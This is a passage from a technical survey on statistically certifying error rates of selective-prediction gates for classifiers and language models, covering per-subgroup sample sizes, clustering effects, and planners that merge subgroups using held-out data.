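Li and Yu ran four tests on each of 336 candidate policies. One test checked how often the policy's list of possible diagnoses contained the true one, and the other three checked for serious errors overall, in melanoma and in squamous-cell carcinoma. Dividing an allowance of 0.05 equally among all 1,344 tests leaves γ ≈ 0.000037 for each. The upper bound on the error rate is then 21.6%, far above the 5% limit, so they refused to certify the claim.

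The subgroup's 42 cases were too few with or without the correction for many tests. A single test at 0.05, with no correction, would give a bound of 6.9%, which is still above the 5% limit. Meeting that limit requires at least 59 error-free cases for a single test and 199 with Li and Yu's correction, so the correction made the shortfall much larger. Melanoma had 302 cases in the same sample and passed at the 5% limit.

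Their chest X-ray experiment also shows how many extra cases the correction requires. At a 1% limit, searching through 2,394 policies required at least 1,233 error-free severe cases. Testing just one policy, chosen in advance on separate data, cut that to 459. The minimum fell only by a factor of 2.7 because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of policies. Only 366 cases were available, so even the single policy could not have passed.

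### One voice-assistant intent out of eight

Basu tried to certify each intent separately, with a 10% error limit and a failure level of 0.10:

| | MASSIVE | NyayaBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intents | 8 | 20 |
| Calibration examples in the largest intent | 167 | 16 |
| Intents that passed | 1 | 0 |

Only the calendar intent passed, and the classifier was right on 92.2% of its queries. The gate served 60.7% of them, and on separate test data only 0.6% of calendar queries were both served and misclassified. The other seven MASSIVE intents had 32 to 78 examples each.

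The one success, the calendar unit, is weaker than a certificate in the sense used here, because Basu limits the joint error. At 60.7% coverage, a joint error of 10% would permit a selective error of about 16.5%. The observed selective error was only about 1%, so the calendar unit might well have passed a test of selective error too, but the guarantee doesn't cover that. Basu also tested each of the eight intents at the full 0.10, without correcting for the number of tests.

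Basu derives a rule of thumb from these results: each intent needs roughly 120 examples. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages that doesn't use the fact that each output is either right or wrong. Its margin of error is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which drops below 0.10 at about 115 examples. The exact binomial minimum at the same failure level is only 22 examples. These can include examples on which the gate abstained, because joint error is a share of all requests.

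The failures on the two datasets therefore have different explanations. On NyayaBench, no intent had more than 16 examples, so none could have passed an exact test even with no errors. On MASSIVE, all seven failing intents had more than 22 examples, and some might have passed with the exact bound at a high enough threshold. Splitting the 0.10 among eight intents would raise the exact minimum to 42, which would again exclude the smallest. Both 22 and 120 examples are enough only if the classifier makes no errors, so neither is a safe sample size to plan for.

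### When examples come in clusters

All of these counts assume that errors are independent. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) shows that this assumption can be far from true. The study used 13,859 values, such as prices and totals, that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Values from the same receipt tended to be right or wrong together, so a second value from a receipt provided less new information than a value from a new receipt.

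Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Gurram estimated design effects of 1.84 to 2.45 across three document collections, so the binomial test overstated the effective sample size by a factor of about two. A unit that needs 287 independent examples would need about 574 at a design effect of 2.

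Correcting for this reduced the share of receipt values that Gurram could certify at a 10% limit from 17.1% to 14.0%. A more cautious method, which treats each receipt as a single observation, certified only 6.0%. Part of that drop arises because the method limits the average error rate per receipt, not the error rate among all accepted values. Gurram regards the per-receipt method as the only one of the three whose assumptions match how documents arrive.

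Tool calls from one user session or several images of one patient could be clustered in the same way. An operator can estimate the design effect from planning data and label proportionally more examples, or sample only one example per session or patient so that the binomial count applies without adjustment.

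## How much traffic four real gates kept as subgroups became finer

The binomial formula gives a unit's chance of passing for an assumed error rate. On a real gate, the error rate depends on the threshold and on how well the score ranks outputs. Priye and colleagues therefore measured certified coverage on four gates while dividing each gate into more and more units. They used precision targets of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and a familywise allowance of 0.10.

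### What each gate serves

| Gate | Predictor | Records | A served output is correct if | Finest units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Qwen2.5-14B | 753 | the call passes the benchmark's official checker | 4 tool categories |
| Comment moderation | Logistic regression on the words used | 8,000 | the blocked comment is toxic | 5 predicted kinds of toxicity |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-18, an image classifier | 1,003 | the predicted lesion class is right | 7 predicted classes |
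| Film recommendation | Matrix factorization, which infers tastes from past ratings | 8,000 | the user rated the film at least 4 | 18 genres |

The moderation data come from Civil Comments, the lesion images from DermaMNIST and the film ratings from MovieLens, all public datasets. The moderation certificates do not cover the kind of toxicity, and the lesion certificates do not cover patient groups. In the film data, each film belongs to the unit for the first genre it lists, so a film listed as both action and romance counts only once.

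Coverage is a share of the outputs that reach the gate. The moderation gate receives only comments that its classifier predicts to be toxic, so a coverage of 0.85 means it blocks 85% of those comments. It does not measure how many toxic comments the classifier missed. The recommendation gate likewise receives only films that the model expects the user to like.

### Coverage with one unit and with the finest units

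| Gate | Model accuracy | Target 0.80, one unit | Target 0.80, finest | Target 0.90, one unit | Target 0.90, finest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Comment moderation | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Skin lesions | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Film recommendation | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Each coverage figure is an average over ten random splits of the same records, and a split in which nothing passed counts as zero. The gate for tool calls, which averaged 0.17, could therefore have served a modest share of traffic in every split or served none in most splits.

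At both targets, all four gates served less traffic with the finest units than with a single unit. The loss ranged from 6 percentage points for lesions at a target of 0.90 to 38 for tool calls at 0.80. The tool-call gate had the fewest records. At a target of 0.90 and a true error of 5%, each of its four units would need at least 179 served examples for an 80% chance of passing, or 716 in total. The dataset has 753 records, which also had to supply the data for planning and for measuring coverage.

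Losses are similar for language models answering exam questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports that certifying a hierarchy of five groups, instead of setting one overall threshold, reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. Those figures are for two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a set of science questions.

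### A stricter target often cost more than finer groups

With one unit, raising the target from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the tool-call gate's coverage by 62 points. Dividing the gate into four units while keeping the target at 0.80 reduced it by 38. The stricter target also reduced coverage more than the finer units did for the lesion gate (48 points versus 28) and the recommendation gate (33 versus 18). For the moderation gate, the finer units reduced coverage by 9 points and the stricter target by 3.

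Raising precision by ten points and dividing into 18 genres are not steps of comparable size, so these differences do not establish a general rule. How far the model's accuracy is above or below the target seems to explain much of the pattern. The single gate served everything in all six combinations of gate and target where the model's accuracy was at least six points above the target. In those cases the gate doesn't need to abstain, and the sample only has to confirm a wide margin.

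The tool-call gate, with a target of 0.80, had a thinner margin. About 83% of its calls were right, so serving all of them would have met the target. But an 80% chance of certifying this would require roughly 760 certification examples by the normal approximation, more than the whole dataset contains. The single gate served 79% of calls on average.

All four models had accuracy below 0.90, so each gate had to reject enough wrong outputs to reach that target. For tool calls, four units with a target of 0.80 together served 41% of calls, while one unit with a target of 0.90 served 17%. The first option serves more calls and provides a separate claim for each category, but it allows twice the error rate.

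### The predictor and its score set the ceiling

Even with a perfect ranking, coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy divided by the precision target. At 0.90, the comparison for a single unit is:

| Gate | Most that a perfect ranking could serve | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 92% | 17% |
| Comment moderation | 99% | 97% |
| Skin lesions | 96% | 52% |
| Film recommendation | 84% | 32% |

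The moderation gate nearly reached its ceiling, while the tool-call gate fell far short of its own, although their models' accuracies differed by only six points. Rabanser and Papernot attribute shortfalls from a perfect ranking to causes including outcomes that the input cannot predict, limits of the model, a score that ranks outputs in the wrong order, and sampling noise. A certificate also requires enough examples to prove the error rate. We cannot separate these causes using the coverage figures alone, but other work on tool calls suggests that poor ranking is a large part of the problem.

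In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores on the same benchmark for eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how often a correct call gets a better score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the best-performing scores, the total log-probability of the generated call, reached 0.76 across four types of request.

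They also had the models abstain on the 30% of requests with the worst scores, using a version of the score that ignores purely syntactic parts of a call. Average accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest type, with one available function, and from 79% to 86% on requests that need several calls chosen from several functions. A model that is right 79% of the time is wrong on 21% of requests, so with a perfect ranking, abstaining on 30% would have removed every error. On the harder type, these models would on average miss a 0.90 target even after abstaining on 30% of requests, before any allowance for sampling error.

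A better confidence score can let a gate keep much more traffic without changing the answers. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared several scores for the same agent, whose answers were 81% accurate. At a 95% accuracy target, the best score, from what the paper calls a confidence score head, kept 62.1% of the workload, and no other score kept more than 22.7%. A perfect ranking could have kept about 85%. These figures are based on measured accuracy without a certificate for each group, so an operator who needed certificates would probably keep less.

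### Why finer units sometimes served more

Coverage did not always fall as units became finer. For film recommendation at a target of 0.80, it rose and then fell:

| Units J | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified coverage | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The lesion gate at 0.90 also kept slightly more traffic with five units (0.58) than with one (0.52), but the difference may be noise because there were only ten divisions of about a thousand images.

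If the same score corresponds to a 5% chance of error in one genre and 25% in another, a shared threshold will be too strict for the first, too lenient for the second, or both. With separate thresholds, the gate can serve more of the first genre and less of the second.

Separate units also have to meet the limit separately, which can reduce coverage even with unlimited data. Suppose that two groups supply half the traffic each, that the error limit is 20%, and that the score carries no information about which outputs are wrong or which group they belong to. The first group has a true error rate of 10%:

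| Error rate in the second group | Overall error rate | One gate serves | Separate gates serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | nothing | the first group, 50% |
| 30% | 20% | everything | the first group, 50% |

In the first row, dividing the gate allows a safe group to be served even though the average across groups fails. In the second, the single gate served an unsafe group only because the other group's low error rate offset it. Dividing the gate removes the unsafe group's traffic, which an operator who wants a guarantee for each group should not have been serving anyway.

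Gurram found that splitting values extracted from documents into three groups increased the share certified on receipts but reduced it on a set of forms. The groups were based on how firmly the software could trace each value to a place on the page. On receipts, where 49% of values were correct, using three groups with a shared error allowance certified 16.0% of values, compared with 9.1% for one pooled group. On the forms, where about 68% were correct, the three groups certified 14.9% and the pooled group 28.0%. The gain on receipts also depended on the model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen2.5-14B replaced Claude Sonnet 5, neither approach certified more than 0.5% of values from the same receipts.

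The second row of the example is a counterexample to Gurram's claim that, with unlimited data and a score that is uninformative within each group, separate thresholds never serve less traffic than a common one. Gurram's proof omits the traffic that a gate loses when it stops serving the group above the limit. Gurram's narrower empirical conclusion, that separate thresholds help where a pooled threshold cannot be certified, better fits the receipts and forms.

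It also fits the four gates reasonably well. Finer units beat a single unit only in combinations where the model's accuracy was below the target, as with recommendation at 0.80 and lesions at 0.90, and in just two of those five. In most of the other combinations, the single gate already served everything, so finer units could not serve more.

*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98.4% accuracy over 1,800 choices of which function to call, but only 52% over 100 decisions about whether any function applied. If a gate served all 1,900 decisions, about 4% would be wrong, well within a 10% error limit. If each category were certified separately, the gate could still serve the first but would have to abstain on much or all of the second. Incorrect calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a common threshold of 0.7 would not exclude them all.

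Separate thresholds help less when the score already accounts for the groups. With a score that included each field's type, Gurram served 32.6% of values. When Gurram removed that information from the score and set separate thresholds by field type instead, coverage fell to 25.0%. Both figures come from a procedure that controls error only on average, not from certificates. Priye and colleagues' score already includes each group's accuracy in the planning data, so it can raise or lower the scores of a whole group. Because it is a logistic regression, it cannot learn that the same rise in confidence means more in one genre than in another, which is one difference that separate thresholds could still exploit.

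There may have been little to gain from dividing tool calls into subgroups. The score that Ye and colleagues tested ranked calls about as well across all four request types together (0.76) as within each type (0.71 to 0.77). That would be consistent with the tool-call gate's coverage falling from 0.79 to 0.67 at the first division, at a target of 0.80, although the two results come from different models and scores.

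However much separate thresholds help, each subgroup needs enough data. With 18 genres, the recommendation gate averages 444 records per genre before any split into planning and certification data. Priye and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in coverage to this shortage of data.

### One model per task, and one call at a time

Each of the four gates used a single trained predictor, which stayed fixed throughout. The ten divisions show how much the results vary with the allocation of records, but not how much they would vary with a retrained model or new data.

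The traffic was also partly artificial. Priye and colleagues kept all the toxic comments and only a sample of the others, so 48.1% of the moderation pool was toxic. On a site with few toxic comments, a larger share of the proposed blocks would probably be false alarms, which would lower accuracy at the gate. The film data contain only films that users chose to rate, and the same users and films can appear in both training and evaluation data.

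The tool-call results cover single requests. If an agent makes ten calls and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studied a gate that accepts or rejects an automatic judge's verdict on an agent's whole attempt. The dataset had 32 tasks with eight attempts each. Under a certificate that treated attempts as independent, the error rate was supposed to exceed the 20% limit at most 5% of the time, but it did so in 17.5% of resamples.

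Qwen2.5-14B dates from 2024, so its coverage figures do not describe current agents. A more accurate model would raise the ceiling on coverage, but its confidence might not rank its answers any better. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) compared models' accuracy on all their answers with their accuracy on the 30% they were most confident about. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 92.4% to 96.8% for GPT-5.4. It barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, so a stricter confidence threshold would have made that model's served answers less accurate.

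## Merging subgroups to certify more traffic

For intents with too few examples to certify, Basu suggests either much larger datasets or pooling information across similar intents. Pooling needs no new labels. In the example with 2,000 certification examples, the two smallest of the four units had 15% and 5% of traffic, and they passed 82.5% and 25.8% of the time. If the operator merges them, the new unit has 400 examples. Only three units now share the familywise allowance of 0.05, so the failure level for each test rises from 0.0125 to 0.0167. The merged unit passes with up to 27 errors, which happens 95.2% of the time if both groups truly have a 5% error rate. Expected certified coverage rises from about 0.93 to

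0.50 × 1.000 + 0.30 × 0.995 + 0.20 × 0.952 ≈ 0.99

The gain depends on the two groups having similar error rates. If the smaller group had a 12% error rate, the merged unit's error rate would be 6.75%, and it would pass only about 55% of the time. Expected certified coverage would be about 0.91, slightly below the 0.92 from leaving the groups separate. Even if the merged unit passed, that would not show that the smaller group met the limit.

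### Scoring a partition

Priye and colleagues score every possible unit by the share of traffic it would serve, multiplied by its chance of passing. For a set of groups S served at threshold t, the score is

v(S, t; J) = q_S(t) × π(⌊N q_S(t)⌋, r_S(t))

Here q_S(t) is the share of all traffic that S would serve, and r_S(t) is its selective error at that threshold. The term ⌊N q_S(t)⌋ is the expected number of served examples in a certification sample of size N, rounded down. The availability π uses the error limit α and the failure level δ/J. Each unit keeps its best threshold from a grid T, and the value of a partition P with J units is the sum

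U_J(P) = Σ_{S in P} max_{t in T} v(S, t; J)

This objective gives no credit for detail. In the example, merging all four groups into one unit would certify practically 100% of traffic, so a planner that was free to choose J would do that and discard every distinction the operator wanted. J also sets the failure level, so a unit's score can change when other units merge. The 30% unit's availability rose from 0.992 to 0.995 just because there was one unit fewer. For both reasons, a fair comparison is between partitions with the same J. The example has six partitions into three units:

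| Merged pair | Expected certified coverage |
|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | 0.99 |
| 30% and 5% | 0.97 |
| 50% and 5% | 0.97 |
| 30% and 15% | 0.96 |
| 50% and 15% | 0.96 |
| 50% and 30% | 0.94 |

Repeating the search for different values of J shows the operator how much traffic each level of detail would cost.

### Finding the best cuts

Checking every partition quickly becomes impossible, as there are about 29 billion ways to divide the 18 film genres into five units. Priye and colleagues instead order the K groups from lowest to highest estimated error rate, breaking ties in favor of the group with the higher average score, and allow only units made of consecutive groups. This leaves 2,380 partitions for 18 genres and five units, and groups with similar estimated error rates end up together.

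The planner searches them by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones. It first finds w(a, b), the best score over all thresholds for the run from group a to group b. Let D(j, b) be the highest total for dividing the first b groups into j units. If the last unit starts just after group a, the first a groups must form the other j − 1 units, and the program already knows the best way to do that. It only has to compare the possible values of a:

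D(j, b) = max over a from j − 1 to b − 1 of [D(j − 1, a) + w(a + 1, b)], with D(0, 0) = 0

Suppose the line in the example runs from the largest group to the smallest, and J = 3. If the last unit is the 5% group alone, it adds 0.013 to the 0.950 from the best two-unit division of the other three groups, for a total of 0.963. If the last unit combines the 15% and 5% groups, it adds 0.190 to the 0.798 from the other two groups, for a total of 0.989. The program selects the second option. It can't merge just the 30% and 5% groups, because they aren't neighbours in the line.

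Scoring the runs takes time proportional to K²|T|, where |T| is the number of thresholds on the grid, and the recurrence takes time proportional to JK². With HWU64's 64 intents and 51 thresholds, there are 2,080 runs and about 106,000 scores, which is a small computation. To forbid merges across a boundary, the operator gives any run that crosses it a score of minus infinity. Priye and colleagues did this to keep units within HWU64's named scenarios.

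### An exact search for an approximate total

Priye and colleagues call this an exact dynamic program. The search is exact only among the unbroken cuts of one particular line, and the quantity it maximizes, U_J, approximates the coverage that the gate will achieve.

One reason is that U_J treats the number of served examples as known. The same shortcut gave a predicted coverage of 0.500 in the earlier case with N = 58, where the true coverage was 0.276.

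The certification procedure can also serve more traffic than planned. If a unit passes at its planned threshold, the procedure tests successively lower thresholds at the same failure level until one fails, then keeps the lowest that passed. The extra tests need no further correction, because a false certificate requires the first unsafe threshold in the sequence to pass, which has probability at most δ/J. These two effects work in opposite directions, so U_J is neither an upper nor a lower limit on expected coverage.

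Priye and colleagues measured the effect of the approximations by calculating every possible outcome for 36 tiny problems with four groups and 20 to 40 certification examples. Allowing only unbroken runs lowered coverage by 0.019 on average and 0.137 at worst, with no loss in 26 of the 36 problems. Averaging over the possible numbers of served examples, instead of using the expected number, raised coverage by 0.008 on average and 0.144 at best.

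In a larger simulation where the planner had to estimate the error rates, the same averaging brought no reliable gain. Mean coverage was 0.273 with averaging and 0.270 without it. Across 80 independent plans, averaging did better in 16, worse in 17 and the same in 47. It also took about 40 times as long to compute.

### How estimated error rates erase the gain

Priye and colleagues then tested the planner on simulated data, where they knew the true rates. They varied the number of groups from 10 to 500, along with the label budget, the balance of traffic and the quality of the score. The comparison was with the support-balanced partition, which ignores the units' chances of passing. Across 1,845 combinations of setting and J, the results were:

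| | Planner given true rates | Planner given estimated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in coverage | 0.157 | 0.005 |
| Wins | 1,366 | 581 |
| Ties | 446 | 832 |
| Losses | 33 | 432 |

With true rates, choosing the right partition certified nearly 16 more requests in every 100. Operators have only estimates, however, and with those the average gain was close to zero and the median was zero. Results varied widely, from a loss of 0.326 at the 5th percentile to a gain of 0.286 at the 95th. On average, the planner did worse than support balancing by 0.066 with 500 groups, where each group has the fewest labels, and by 0.023 when the score ranked outputs weakly.

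Maximising a noisy estimate favours partitions that were lucky in the planning data. Suppose that a gate serves all requests from 50 equally common groups, that every group has a true error rate of 8%, and that the operator has 20 planning labels for each. About nine groups will show no errors by chance, and the planner will put them at the front of the line. If it merges those nine into a unit, it will estimate their joint error rate from the same 180 labels. Its estimate is the number of errors plus a half, divided by the number of served examples plus one, so it gets

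0.5 / 181 ≈ 0.3%

With 1,000 certification examples, five units, a 10% error limit and a familywise allowance of 0.10, the planner would estimate that this unit is almost certain to pass. But the unit's true error rate is 8%, so it would pass only about 8% of the time. Pooling data usually averages out sampling noise, but it can't when the planner has merged the groups because noise made their error rates look low.

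A later audit by Priye and colleagues found overestimates of this kind. When the same planning labels were used to build the candidate partitions and to choose among them, the chosen partition's estimated coverage was on average 0.343 above its true expected coverage. That gap includes both approximation errors in U_J and luck.

Luck in choosing the winner also does not explain the whole gap between the two planners. The estimates for individual units and thresholds are noisy, and so is the order of the line, which was usually worse than a random order in a separate test. Priye and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed. Choosing among the partitions with separate planning labels recovers part of the lost gain.

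On real data, planning with estimates did better than the simulations might suggest. Priye and colleagues compared it with support balancing on the four gates, over ten divisions of each dataset:

| Gate | Precision target | Units J | Support-balanced coverage | Planner's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 0.70 | 3 | 0.846 | 0.916 |
| Comment moderation | 0.90 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.731 |
| Skin lesions | 0.85 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.760 |
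| Film recommendation | 0.85 | 5 | 0.360 | 0.448 |

The planner won on three gates and lost by 14 points on the fourth. On HWU64, with units confined to named scenarios and DeBERTa as the classifier, its partition beat support balancing at 21 units and by a wider margin at 34, where it served 35.2% of traffic against 17.4%. Part of that advantage may come from how the planner distributes units among scenarios, which the support-balanced version does by a fixed rule. The four gates have at most 18 groups, and the scenario boundaries on HWU64 rule out most merges, so the planner probably had fewer lucky combinations to find than in the simulations with 500 groups.

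### Clustering classes with similar scores

Researchers working on prediction sets started merging earlier because they had the same shortage of data. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With one threshold for all classes and a 90% target, the sets contained the true label 89.8% of the time overall, but the rate was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

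A separate threshold for each class would fix this if every class had enough labels. At a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinite threshold, so that class appears in every prediction set. Too little data therefore makes prediction sets larger, whereas it makes a gate abstain.

Ding and colleagues' method, clustered conformal prediction, divides the calibration data at random into two parts. It uses one part to summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile, and to group classes with similar summaries. The grouping is done with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and gives more weight to classes with more examples. The method uses the other part to calculate one threshold for each cluster. Classes too rare to cluster get the threshold for the whole dataset.

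The three approaches compared as follows on ImageNet, using the model's own probabilities as scores. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's coverage and the 90% target.

| Average examples per class | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | gap 5.2, 1.9 labels per set | gap 7.7, 354.4 labels | gap 4.9, 2.5 labels |
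| 20 | gap 5.2, 1.9 labels | gap 5.4, 23.0 labels | gap 3.9, 2.7 labels |
| 75 | gap 5.2, 1.9 labels | gap 2.8, 4.2 labels | gap 2.8, 2.7 labels |

Clustering helped most when classes had an intermediate number of examples. Ding and colleagues suggest a shared threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, and consider separate thresholds a good choice once even the rarest class has about 100. They warn that these cutoffs depend on the data and the score.

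The guarantee holds for each cluster on average, and it extends to individual classes only to the extent that they are similar. If the score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε at every point, each class has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. A similar result holds for a gate. If the selective errors of the groups in a unit differ by at most ε, and the unit's error is at most α, then every group's error is at most α + ε, because the lowest group error cannot exceed the unit's average. With a 10% limit and groups within three percentage points of each other, no group's error could exceed 13%. But the operator would need evidence that the groups are that close.

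Merging unlike groups can leave some of them below the target, however much calibration data is available. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that under a shared threshold, the groups' deviations from the target, weighted by group size, sum to zero when the scores have a continuous distribution. Any group above the target is therefore balanced by others below it.

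Priye and colleagues' planner optimises for certified traffic rather than similarity, which is the usual objective in clustering. Unlike k-means, it uses each cluster's size and chance of passing, but it will merge dissimilar groups if that increases total certified traffic.

### When a class has no examples to cluster by

Clustering needs some labelled examples to determine which classes are alike. *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration* (2024) keeps a guarantee for every class without clustering. It also excludes labels that the model ranks below a limit, which makes the prediction sets smaller. But *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) points out that both methods still divide the calibration data, by cluster or by class, which is a particular problem when most classes are rare.

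In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) set thresholds for classes with no calibration examples. They use mainly the classifier's weights for each class to predict how much its threshold should differ from the shared one. For ImageNet classes whose calibration examples they had removed, this raised coverage of the worst-served class by 5.8 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 11.0) at the same average set size.

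The method works only because it applies about a tenth of each correction it predicts. The worst class's coverage was 58 points lower when the corrections were applied in full. Corrections that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong for one class, much as the planner's estimates can be badly wrong for one unit. The formal guarantee also covers only the average over all classes with calibration data, so the method could suggest a starting threshold for a rare group but could not certify it.

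Another option is to guarantee only the average of the classes' coverage rates, as *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) does. Rare classes count as much as common ones in this average, but a class can still have poor coverage when the average is high.

### Falling back to a broader group

An operator who has declared a hierarchy of permitted merges can use the data to decide how far to merge each group. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) applies this to predictions made from different combinations of data sources. Ten sources, each present or missing, give 1,024 combinations, but grouping cases by the number of missing sources leaves only 11 groups. A combination keeps its own group if it has enough data and otherwise joins a broader one. The method makes these assignments using one part of the calibration data and calculates the guarantees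 using another.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes a gate that makes a similar choice for each question. It tries the most specific certified group first and moves to broader groups if the score is too low. A broader group's threshold therefore applies only to questions left unanswered at the narrower levels. By default, the method uses the same calibration examples to set the narrow thresholds and then to test the broader group on the examples that remain. This keeps the most data at every level but breaks the formal guarantee, because the remaining examples depend on thresholds chosen with those same examples. Using separate data for each level restores the guarantee but leaves fewer examples for every test.

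## Choosing a partition on held-out data

A planner that proposes merges and scores them with the same labels tends to favour merges that look good by chance on those labels. Priye and colleagues therefore use half of the planning labels to build several candidate partitions and the other half to choose among them. Neither step uses the certification labels.

### From planning labels to certificates

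For a requested number of units J, the procedure has five steps:

1. Shuffle the planning labels and divide them into a construction half and a selection half.
2. Fit the confidence score on the construction half, then build eight candidate partitions, with a starting threshold for every unit.
3. Freeze the candidates. On the selection half, estimate each unit's traffic share and error rate again at its frozen threshold, and recompute the partition's expected certified coverage. Keep the partition with the highest total.
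4. Refit the score on all the planning labels and update the starting thresholds, leaving the partition unchanged.
5. On the certification data, test each unit at level δ/J, moving down from its starting threshold and stopping at the first failure. If a unit fails its first test, the gate abstains on all of its traffic.

One of the eight candidates comes from direct optimisation, the dynamic program that maximises estimated coverage. The support-balanced candidate orders the groups from lowest to highest estimated error and divides them into consecutive units with about the same number of examples. The equal-count candidate uses the same order but gives each unit about the same number of groups. The other five candidates also balance the number of examples, but they order the groups randomly instead of by estimated error.

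The earlier case of 50 equally common groups, each with a true error rate of 8% and 20 planning labels, shows why the second half is needed. Each half has ten labels per group. On the construction half, about 22 groups will have no errors by chance, and the planner might merge ten of them into a unit with an estimated error rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. The selection half has 100 other labels from the same ten groups. With about eight errors among them, the estimate becomes 8.5/101, or 8.4%. Under the same certification settings as before, the unit's estimated chance of passing falls from nearly 100% to about 8%, compared with a true chance of about 12%.

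The chosen partition's estimated coverage still tends to be too high, because the highest of eight noisy totals is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. In Priye and colleagues' audit, it was too high by an average of 0.047 with separate selection data, compared with 0.343 when the construction labels were also used to choose the partition.

### Why a poor choice costs only coverage

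The certification labels play no part in choosing among the eight partitions, so the chosen partition can be treated as fixed in advance. The familywise limit δ therefore holds whichever partition the selection half favours, even the worst one. With a bad partition, more units fail and the gate abstains more.

Priye and colleagues checked this in simulations. Across 1,770 combinations of setting and J, they found no statistically significant excess of false certificates. In a separate study of 15 methods, the highest average rate for any method in any condition was 3.05%, compared with the 10% allowed.

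The certification step follows a scheme in *Learn then Test* (2021), which uses one part of the data to decide the order of the tests and fresh data to run them. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) split their data in a similar way for engineering design. An optimiser looks for the cheapest design that a learned model predicts will meet a requirement, such as water pressure in a pipe network, with a safety margin to allow for the model's errors. They choose the shape of the margin on one set of problems, fix it, and certify it on another set, with a limit of 12% on the share of designs that violate the requirement. They checked 22 certified margins on new problems, and the highest violation rate was 5%. All eight rejected margins that they checked exceeded the limit. When they repeated the certification of all 40 margins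 on fresh problems, 39 got the same decision.

Reusing data that should be kept separate can push error above the intended limit. Gurram fitted a flexible confidence score and its threshold on the same values extracted from receipts. The resulting gate accepted 41.6% of values, but the average error among them was 12.7%, and error exceeded the 10% limit in 95% of repeated splits. With separate data for the score and the threshold, average error fell to 9.2% and coverage to 26.6%. The procedure aims to control error only on average, so neither result is a certificate, but much of the lost coverage came from a gate that exceeded the error limit.

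An operator can also choose the grouping on the certification data and use a stricter test to account for that choice. Gurram did this by testing with a fifth of the error allowance. At limits of 15% and above, the method almost always chose groups based on how firmly the software could trace a value to the page. At 10%, it chose a single pooled group in 29 of 40 splits, which Gurram attributes to low statistical power. A separate selection set leaves the whole allowance for certification but uses up labels.

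### Gains on simulated data

Priye and colleagues compared the held-out method with simpler planners in 1,340 combinations of simulated setting and J:

| Held-out method compared with | Mean gain in coverage | Median gain | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-balanced | 0.060 | 0.0015 | 744 | 375 | 221 |
| Equal-count | 0.058 | 0.0009 | 723 | 375 | 242 |
| Direct optimisation | 0.072 | 0.00001 | 673 | 381 | 286 |
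| Average random-order partition | 0.021 | 0 | 548 | 359 | 433 |

The means are much larger than the medians because a minority of settings produced most of the gain. Coverage improved by more than 0.05 over support balancing in about a third of combinations, and over random orders in about a sixth.

The last row matters most for judging the method. Subtracting it from the first row shows that the average random-order partition beat support balancing by about 0.039, so an operator could have got roughly two-thirds of the 0.060 gain by shuffling the groups without scoring anything. The median shortfall from the planner with true rates was practically the same for the held-out method (0.0611) and a random-order partition (0.0608), compared with 0.131 for support balancing.

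The 0.060 and the 0.157 that the planner with true rates gained over support balancing are averages over different pools of simulated settings, so their ratio, 38%, does not measure how much of the possible gain the method recovers. The 0.060 also leaves out the cases J = 1 and J = K, where all the planners give the same partition. The pools differ enough to change which simple planner looks better. Direct optimisation beat support balancing by 0.005 in the pool behind the 0.157, but the table implies that it lost by 0.012 in the pool behind the 0.060.

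The gain also depends heavily on the confidence score. The gain averaged 0.122 with an ideal score and 0.114 with a strong learned one, but only 0.007 with a weak score and 0.0004 with an uninformative one. If the score ranks outputs poorly, a stricter threshold can't do much to bring a unit's error below the limit, so many units probably fail however the planner draws them.

### What produced the gain

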